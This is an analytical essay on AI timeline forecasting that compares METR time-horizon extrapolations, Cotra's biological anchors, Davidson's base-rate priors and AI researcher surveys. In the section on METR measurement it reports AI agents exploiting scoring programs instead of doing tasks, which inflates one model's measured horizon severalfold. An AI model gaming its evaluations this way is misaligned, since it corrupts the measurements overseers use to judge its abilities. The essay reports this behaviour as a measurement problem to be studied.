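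| Finishing length | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 28 months | 42 months | 64 months |
| 10 work-years | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 work-years | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

In the faster case, Lifland's whole range of endpoints fits within 13 months. The doublings get shorter so quickly that their total time never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however long the task at the endpoint is. In the slower case, the same range covers 25 years. The five-year spread therefore holds only if the doubling time stays constant.

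The recent rise in speed is one argument for the faster case. Another is that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills for a longer project. But Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that this might not carry over to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

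An AI that does better than people at tasks of every length could still have a finite time horizon, despite the argument that its horizon must be infinite. METR scores systems on whether they complete a task, not on whether they do better than people, and even people succeed less often as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues compared curves using systems released up to March 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because, as with RE-Bench, early data cannot show where the ceiling would be. The lack of a visible ceiling is some evidence that growth will continue for the next few doublings, but much weaker evidence that it will last through the sixteenth.

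Later results counted against the fastest projected growth. In *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter replied that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year. The best reading early in 2026, about 70 minutes, was still almost two doublings short. The results missed that particular line, but other faster-than-exponential curves would have passed through 70 minutes.

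In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly strong reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over 2 hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up by roughly half without any large jump. The reported November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter still. These figures could fit a trend that is steadily accelerating or one that sped up once or twice, and the two would give very different dates beyond 2028.

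AI could also accelerate the trend by doing AI research. This became more plausible in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Lifland and Jurkovic model this effect separately from the shape of the curve. This effect and the chance of faster growth explain most of why Lifland's median from the model was August 2027, years before the 73 months in the constant case would end. The model also adds about 4 months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about 1.2 months because companies have better systems internally than they release.

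Lifland's May 2025 revision moved this model's median to February 2029. About 13 months of that shift came from the change for diminishing returns. About 5 more came from letting the chance of faster-than-exponential growth rise with the horizon instead of fixing it at the start. Together, these changes moved the date by a year and a half, and neither required a new measurement from METR.

### What METR could still measure in 2026

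METR needs tasks that an AI fails as well as tasks it completes, or nothing constrains the fitted curve at long task lengths. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) notes that METR's first set of tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

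METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. David Rein of METR had warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

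In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that limits how sharply the fitted curve responds to the data. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, only a third of a doubling. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it was using.

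Cheating causes a larger problem. METR's reviewers look for runs in which an AI exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and they can change the score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the choice of how to score cheating moves the starting point of the extrapolation by more than 16 months.

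The 80% horizon is less affected by the shortage of long tasks because it depends on shorter ones. Marcus observes that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic's model uses the 80% horizon, so the noise in METR's headline figure doesn't directly affect the dates it forecasts. But cheating can still distort the curve, and the shortage would affect the 80% horizon too as systems improved. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and recommend using time horizons alongside other indicators.

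The November update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, so METR can again look for failures among long tasks. Longer tasks are also harder to time, because a professional can need weeks to complete one.

### Problems that longer tasks may not contain

Even a perfectly measured trend would help forecast transformative AI only if longer tasks required the abilities AI still lacked. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the result. Real projects often have changing goals, depend on other people, or produce results that colleagues disagree about. METR calls such work messier, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks. AI also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

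Jurkovic used METR's original results to estimate the size of this gap. On tasks under an hour, AI reached about 60% success on the messier half in February 2025, 15 months after it had passed that level on the tidier half. On longer tasks, the delay was 7 months, and the success rate on messy work was still only about 10%. If the delay stays between 7 and 15 months, forecasters can still use the trend in tidy tasks by moving the dates later, but the trend becomes misleading if the delay grows.

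METR's study of other domains supports the more hopeful reading. METR compared software with areas such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends starting from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference equals 3.3 doublings, or 15 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. If the slopes match, even large differences in level would therefore shift the dates by years rather than decades. However, the data for many of these domains are less robust than METR's own, and Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

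The best data on real research tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is still fast but slower than the 3.6 months METR reported.

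A work week is about 18 times as long as a little over two hours, so the length of task that agents can complete in real work at OpenAI is about four doublings behind the length they can complete in METR's tests. The gap varies by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The curve through OpenAI's figures supports this, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes. But none of the four success rates is anywhere near 80%, so that result depends on extending the curve well beyond the data. Naam has a stronger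 case that horizons are shorter in real work than that they have nearly stopped growing there.

METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached meaningful levels. On larger budgets, people still achieved more for the same money. Most of the human effort had gone into ideas that didn't work, so judging which idea to try is a large part of this job, and a longer coding task doesn't necessarily test that judgment.

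In November METR included tasks that depend more directly on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had AI models design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Poor judgement is a known problem, so it belongs in L, but the difficulty of solving it could still add years to U. None of the results included a useful evaluation, so METR has no rising success rate on that task to extend. The models might produce useful evaluations after one more doubling on the coding tasks, or only after researchers find a way to train judgement where nobody can quickly check the answer. Lifland's twentyfold allowance covers the delay if 19 more months of the usual progress would be enough. If the models need a new training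 method, the 19 months is a guess about how long researchers will take to find one, and METR's slope gives no information about that.

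## Estimates from brain computation and from base rates

Two older methods of estimating when advanced AI will arrive don't depend on which abilities it still lacks. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain and its evolution as guides, and then projected when a developer could afford that much. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, left the technology out and reasoned from how long researchers had tried and failed to build AGI. Cotra's model gave about a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100, while Davidson's central estimate for AGI by then was 20%. They were forecasting slightly different events, since Davidson's AGI must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

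### The anchors and the dates they gave

Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system that would count as transformative AI if run in many copies. She measured computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. By Davidson's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 had the largest training run as of September 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million.

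The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She chose six ways to count this, called them biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 35%, shared with the long horizon |
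| Genome | Training a network with the brain's processing speed and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with years of experience per lesson | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | Up to 12 days of experience per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | Up to 32 years of experience per lesson | 10³⁷ | See short horizon |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
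| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

The horizon in this table is not METR's time horizon. It is the amount of experience a system needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, that might be the length of the sentence. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, each being the time a system takes to process as much material as a person does in one second, or three to four words when reading. For the network anchors:

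training computation = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per lesson × number of lessons

The first term comes from the brain's estimated processing speed. The third comes from scaling laws, which are measured relations between a network's size, its training data and its performance. Nobody could calculate the second term, which can vary by a factor of a billion, and Cotra considered it the largest uncertainty in her report.

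The other medians also involve judgement. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, Davidson multiplied 10¹⁵ operations per second, a colleague's median estimate for the brain, by the number of seconds in thirty years and got 10²⁴. Cotra's median for nearly the same quantity is ten thousand times higher. One of her reasons was that engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones. Another was that a low figure implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would be transformative. AlphaStar was not transformative.

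The anchors' medians span 13 powers of ten. Counting up from the lowest anchor, the cumulative weight reaches 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the overall median is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

To turn this requirement into dates, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Until these trends reach their limits, they together increase effective computation about 2.5-fold each year. Effective computation accounts for both the number of operations and how efficiently algorithms use them.

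At that rate, a hundred-billionfold increase on GPT-3 takes about 28 years, until 2048. Cotra's full calculation, which includes the limits and the full range of anchors, gave a slightly later date. It put the probability of transformative AI at 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### Faster growth than the model assumed

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040, and gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had seen faster progress than she expected and had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. Part of the shift also came from her lowering the bar for what counts as transformative.

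Four years later, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of the forecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year over that period. Each year, developers used 3.6 times as much computation, and better algorithms made it about 3 times as productive. Alexander puts Cotra's expected total growth at 3.6-fold a year. This is above the 2.5 calculated here, presumably because she expected a rapid build-up before 2025.

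She was close on spending and prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Her main source was a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match an older system halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model. By the simple calculation from GPT-3, this adjustment alone moved the date from 2042 to 2048. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains, and matching that older image system was an easy task.

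The next table shows when effective computation reaches each anchor's median, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and holding growth constant.

| Anchor | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2037 |

Measured in raw FLOP, the largest training runs are still below the median for every one of Cotra's anchors. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 gives about 6 × 10²⁶ for 2026, about 15 times short of the lifetime anchor. But the anchors assume 2020 algorithms. Adjusted for improvements since then, a 2026 run would be worth about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well past the lifetime anchor and about 200 times short of the short-horizon one. AI companies have therefore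 probably passed the lowest anchor without producing a transformative model, which is evidence against that anchor but leaves the others untested.

The anchors also matter less than they seemed to in 2020. The dates they give span 33 years if available computation grows slowly, but only 13 if it grows quickly. Alexander reports that removing all but a middle anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for prices and algorithmic efficiency. She allowed for enormous uncertainty about how much computation was needed but very little about how fast available computation would grow, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

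Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, adding the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and got a median of 2043. Crox used Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030. The difference shows how much the inputs matter, but it can't confirm the anchors, because AGI hasn't arrived and the amount of computation it requires is still a guess. According to Sarma and colleagues, models based on computation now generally centre on the 2030s, and the most influential ones haven't been independently validated.

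### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he observes that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power each level requires. Ignorance of either is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

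He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a brain therefore has to do many things in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. He thinks comparing their computation seems informative only because people know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

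The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because more computation has repeatedly improved AI, and nobody has found a similar pattern for watts. Epoch AI notes that many methods proposed decades ago became competitive only when researchers had more computation, and that the gains follow regular scaling laws. This supports Cotra's choice to track computation, but it doesn't establish how much is enough, which she took from biology.

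Yudkowsky also argued that such estimates are predictably too high, because as knowledge accumulates, researchers will find methods that need less computation than the one a forecaster can currently describe. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought she had treated them only as reducing the computation needed by the same method. If progress since 2006 had only halved the computation needed every two or three years, researchers could match any AI system of 2021 with methods from before deep learning and roughly fifty times the computation, which he found absurd. Later data support him on this point, since threefold improvement a year would amount to a factor of about 14 million over the same fifteen years.

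Cotra's defenders answered that she had never meant to identify the exact route. Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the estimate as a rough upper bound. If training one huge model by brute force, an expensive approach, would produce transformative AI by 2050, any better idea could only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky had included this reply in his own dialogue and granted that it had some merit, but he still held that the biological estimate provides very little information about arrival times.

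The bound holds only if enough computation would produce transformative AI. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not by their environment. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment rich enough to reward intelligence, which would take an unknown amount of computation. Other obstacles might remain however much computation is available. For example, if AI can't judge which research ideas are promising because nobody knows how to score such choices during training, a larger training run won't fix that.

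Each side has since proved partly right. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. He had argued that AGI would come sooner, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first has happened so far. Alexander sees no paradigm change since 2020 that makes Cotra's measure useless, and even the recent practice of letting models compute for longer before they answer didn't do so. Her way of measuring progress has held up better than her critics expected, but how much progress transformative AI requires is still as uncertain as they said.

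Cotra accounted for unforeseen problems through the weights she gave her six anchors. She treated every difficulty as a need for more computation, so a forecaster who expects many surprises would put more weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Her only explicit allowance is the 10% she reserved for the possibility that the requirement is higher than all six. If those cases contribute nothing before 2050, removing them would raise the probability of transformative AI by that year from 47% to 52% and bring the median forward by a few years at most. Cotra also thought her model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of bottlenecks such as regulation. She thought they were too low for late dates, because researchers would find other routes, but the largest error so far was in the pace of work.

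### Counting years without success

Davidson started by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a conference at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI in the coming years.

Pierre-Simon Laplace answered a similar question about the sunrise with his rule of succession. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1) / (N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, each year without it counts as a failure, so after n failures the chance of success next year is 1 / (n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance is 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by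 2036.

Davidson rejected this result because of what the rule implies about 1956. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so fast. He therefore replaced Laplace's one half with p, the chance a person would have given to success in the first year:

chance next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

The chance of failing in every one of the next m years is a product in which most terms cancel, which leaves:

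chance within m years = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

After 70 years without success, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%, if p is 1/2, and 10/379, or about 2.6%, if p is 1/300.

| First-year chance (p) | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
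| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Seventy years without AGI cut an optimist's estimate of its annual chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but a pessimist's only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against getting it soon. To put the chance by 2036 below about 5%, someone would need to have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

With a 1956 start, the formula also gives at most a 12.5% chance (10/80) over the next ten years, even if p is 1. A higher estimate requires a later start or a different way of counting attempts.

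### The choices behind Davidson's 8%

Davidson chose p by looking for groups of comparable projects, known as reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests for p | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
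| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The figure for conjectures rests on the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. For the class he considered most relevant, he had only 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Successes are easier to remember than failures, so such a list makes research look more likely to succeed than it is. He tried to correct for this in the cautious figure of 1/300, which became his central estimate, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

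Yudkowsky's objection to the biological comparison also applies to this step. A past technology's record gives a base rate for AGI only if the two are similar enough, and no calculation establishes that they are. Using several reference classes protects against one bad comparison, but it doesn't help if AGI differs from all of them in the same way, for instance by requiring many separate breakthroughs when each past technology required one or two.

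The start date is a second judgement. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. At his central p, the chance by 2036 is 4.2% with a 1956 start, 4.8% with 2000 and 2.3% with 1650. Someone could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The chance is then 0.22% if every year counts equally, but about 3% if years of faster technological progress count for more.

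The definition of an attempt matters more. Davidson tried defining it as a calendar year, as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have ever done, and as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run.

| One attempt is | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
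| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The chances of AGI by 2036 rise down the table because AI research has been growing unusually fast. Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and 11% as the rate for AI, which makes about ten attempts a year instead of four. Computation grows faster still. For the computation row, he gave slightly more weight to the largest run in 2036 costing $100 million than to it costing $100 billion. If computation per run has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2020 while the price of computation halved every 2.5 years, the largest run passed $100 million around 2023, so he would now have to count many more attempts.

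Davidson combined the versions with weights he set by intuition, giving 30% to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. His central result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The chance by 2036 ranged from 1% with less favourable inputs to 18% with more favourable ones.

He meant these figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for whatever else a person knows. The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI already is. He thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. Five years later, the same omission may make them too low. When the count is in calendar years and p is 1/300, the formula treats the time since 2020 as six more failures, no matter how much AI has improved, and the annual chance falls from 1/364 to 1/370.

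The choice of p already accounts for unforeseen problems. By choosing 1/300, a forecaster says that a field starting on something like AGI would have an even chance of finishing within 299 years, whatever obstacles it knows about or discovers on the way. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple version to within a factor of two, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does. The method is therefore hard to undermine by discovering a new problem or to improve by solving one. A forecaster who expects AGI to hold more surprises than past technologies can lower p to 1/1000, which reduces the chance over the next ten years from 2.6% to 0.9%, but can't use the record of those technologies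 to check that expectation.

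## Surveys of AI researchers and the breadth of their answers

Cotra's anchors and Davidson's base rates both leave out what AI researchers know about the problems they work on. The research project AI Impacts has asked these researchers four times since 2016 when they expect machines to outperform human workers. It published the latest answers, from December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the latest median was 2098.

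### How the answers became a date

The 2022 and 2023 surveys are the best documented, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). In 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the past year, offered payment, and revealed little about the subject in advance. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and had 738 respondents (17%). For the latest survey, the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies (10%) in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

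Low response rates can bias a survey if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, and only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts and alarmists evidently didn't dominate the survey, but the low percentage also means that most respondents were estimating the date of an event they had never considered at length.

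The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. This could make the median forecast too late. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate how many years earlier the median would be if the sample included more company researchers.

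Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three pairs, a gamma distribution, in which the relative likelihood of arrival t years from now is proportional to:

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over time. The survey's median is the year in which the average of all respondents' probabilities reaches 50%. If three people give chances of 90%, 50% and 10% by 2047, their combined median is 2047, though only one of them thinks arrival by that date is as likely as not.

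The date sometimes comes from the fitted curve and not from the respondent. Half the respondents state probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Suppose someone answers 10%, 19% and 41%. A gamma curve with k = 1 matches all three and reaches 50% after about 66 years, but another curve could match them equally well and reach 50% much later or never. The median for every occupation in 2023 was 93 years away, so for these respondents it depends heavily on the curve beyond their last answer.

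| Survey | Respondents | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

News reports usually quote only the dates by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a first report that put that year's median at 2059, acknowledged that leaving out the similar question about occupations biased the figure. Pooling the 2023 answers to both questions would give a median somewhere between 2047 and 2116.

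### Tasks and occupations

The first question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second concerns "full automation of labor", which is reached when, for every occupation, unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

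Unless respondents overlooked it, that instruction rules out the explanation from Sarma and colleagues that the later date includes time for deployment.

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so a 50% chance of the first by 2047 implies at least about a 50% chance of the second by then. But the combined forecast for occupations reached only 10% in 2037 and didn't reach 50% until 2116. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations. Slow adoption wouldn't explain the gap, however, because the survey asked when machines would be able to do the work, whether or not anyone used them.

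Grace and colleagues generally gave different versions of a question to different random groups of researchers. The gap therefore shows that similar groups gave very different dates depending on the version they received, not that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents might have had good reasons to treat tasks and occupations differently. A good reason is harder to find for the other difference in wording, because the event is the same in both versions. Half the respondents name the years by which they would give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half give its probability by specified years. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2040 should give consistent answers in both formats.

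In 2023, researchers asked to name the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, in about 2040. When others were asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in about 2057. Asking for probabilities had also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that people who are unsure treat the three periods as a scale and spread their probabilities across it. Numbers offered as examples can have even larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked, with much lower estimates after they saw examples of very unlikely events.

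If researchers had calculated their dates, it should have made little difference whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. A researcher who added up the work left on known problems, allowed for unforeseen ones and divided by the rate of progress would have a single distribution of dates that could answer either question. The dates for tasks and occupations should also have been close, because both events require the same work. Rounding could explain a difference of a few years, but gaps of 17 years between formats and 69 years between tasks and occupations suggest that most respondents formed a rough impression while reading the question.

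The survey's shorter-term questions, which ask about individual tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, support this. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved 15 to later dates and 3 to earlier ones. Over the same period, the date by which they expected machines to be able to do all tasks moved 14 years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 individual tasks moved one year earlier on average. These forecasts could be consistent if researchers had come to expect less work beyond the listed tasks, or faster progress later on, but the changes in the listed tasks' dates can't explain the shift in the date for all tasks.

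### Different readings and averaged errors

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations, and suggest that people may think of the two as less closely connected than they are. Respondents also reach the occupation question only after estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers will be automated, and then thinking of an occupation they expect to be among the last. Only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

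The series may be a better way to ask. Someone imagining "every task" may picture office work, while someone who has just considered surgery and then looked for an even harder job has had to think about obstacles. In that case the later date would be the more careful one, but the result would still show that the problems researchers consider depend on what the survey has just brought to mind.

Another defence of surveys is that an average can be more accurate than the people in it. If some researchers are too hopeful and others too gloomy, their errors partly cancel. Each answer can be written as:

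answer = true date + shared error + personal error

The 2023 survey's date for when AI could do every task is based on 1,714 answers. Averaging that many independent answers shrinks the typical personal error about 41-fold (roughly the square root of 1,714), but it doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares. A question's wording affects everyone who gets the same version, so its effects remain in averages over hundreds of people. An obstacle that nobody in the field has noticed would also produce a shared error, and asking a different version of the question wouldn't reveal it.

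Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The surveys do seem to record changes in opinion reliably, although they leave decades of doubt about the date itself. Researchers clearly came to expect AI sooner between 2022 and 2023. Both medians moved earlier, and even the question format that gave the later date in 2023 produced a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022. The 2023 survey had a larger sample, but its respondents from the two venues surveyed in 2022 had much the same opinions as the full sample.

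### A panel with a stricter question

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' median date is later.

The panel's definition is demanding and requires AGI to be on sale, but the AI Impacts definition is stricter in other ways. It includes physical work, exempts only work where being human is itself an advantage, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's AGI can cost five times as much as people and fall short of a 90th-percentile professional on a tenth of the tasks. Yet the researchers gave the earlier date, 2042. The time needed to bring a product to market could explain a year or two of the gap. The rest probably comes from who was asked and how, because the researchers answered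 more than a year before the panel did, and the large improvement in AI in between would be expected to make the panel's date earlier.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030. The superforecasters' figures of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028 are more consistent with each other. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered each question separately. AI may already have reached eight hours, based on the rough conversion used earlier for METR's November update.

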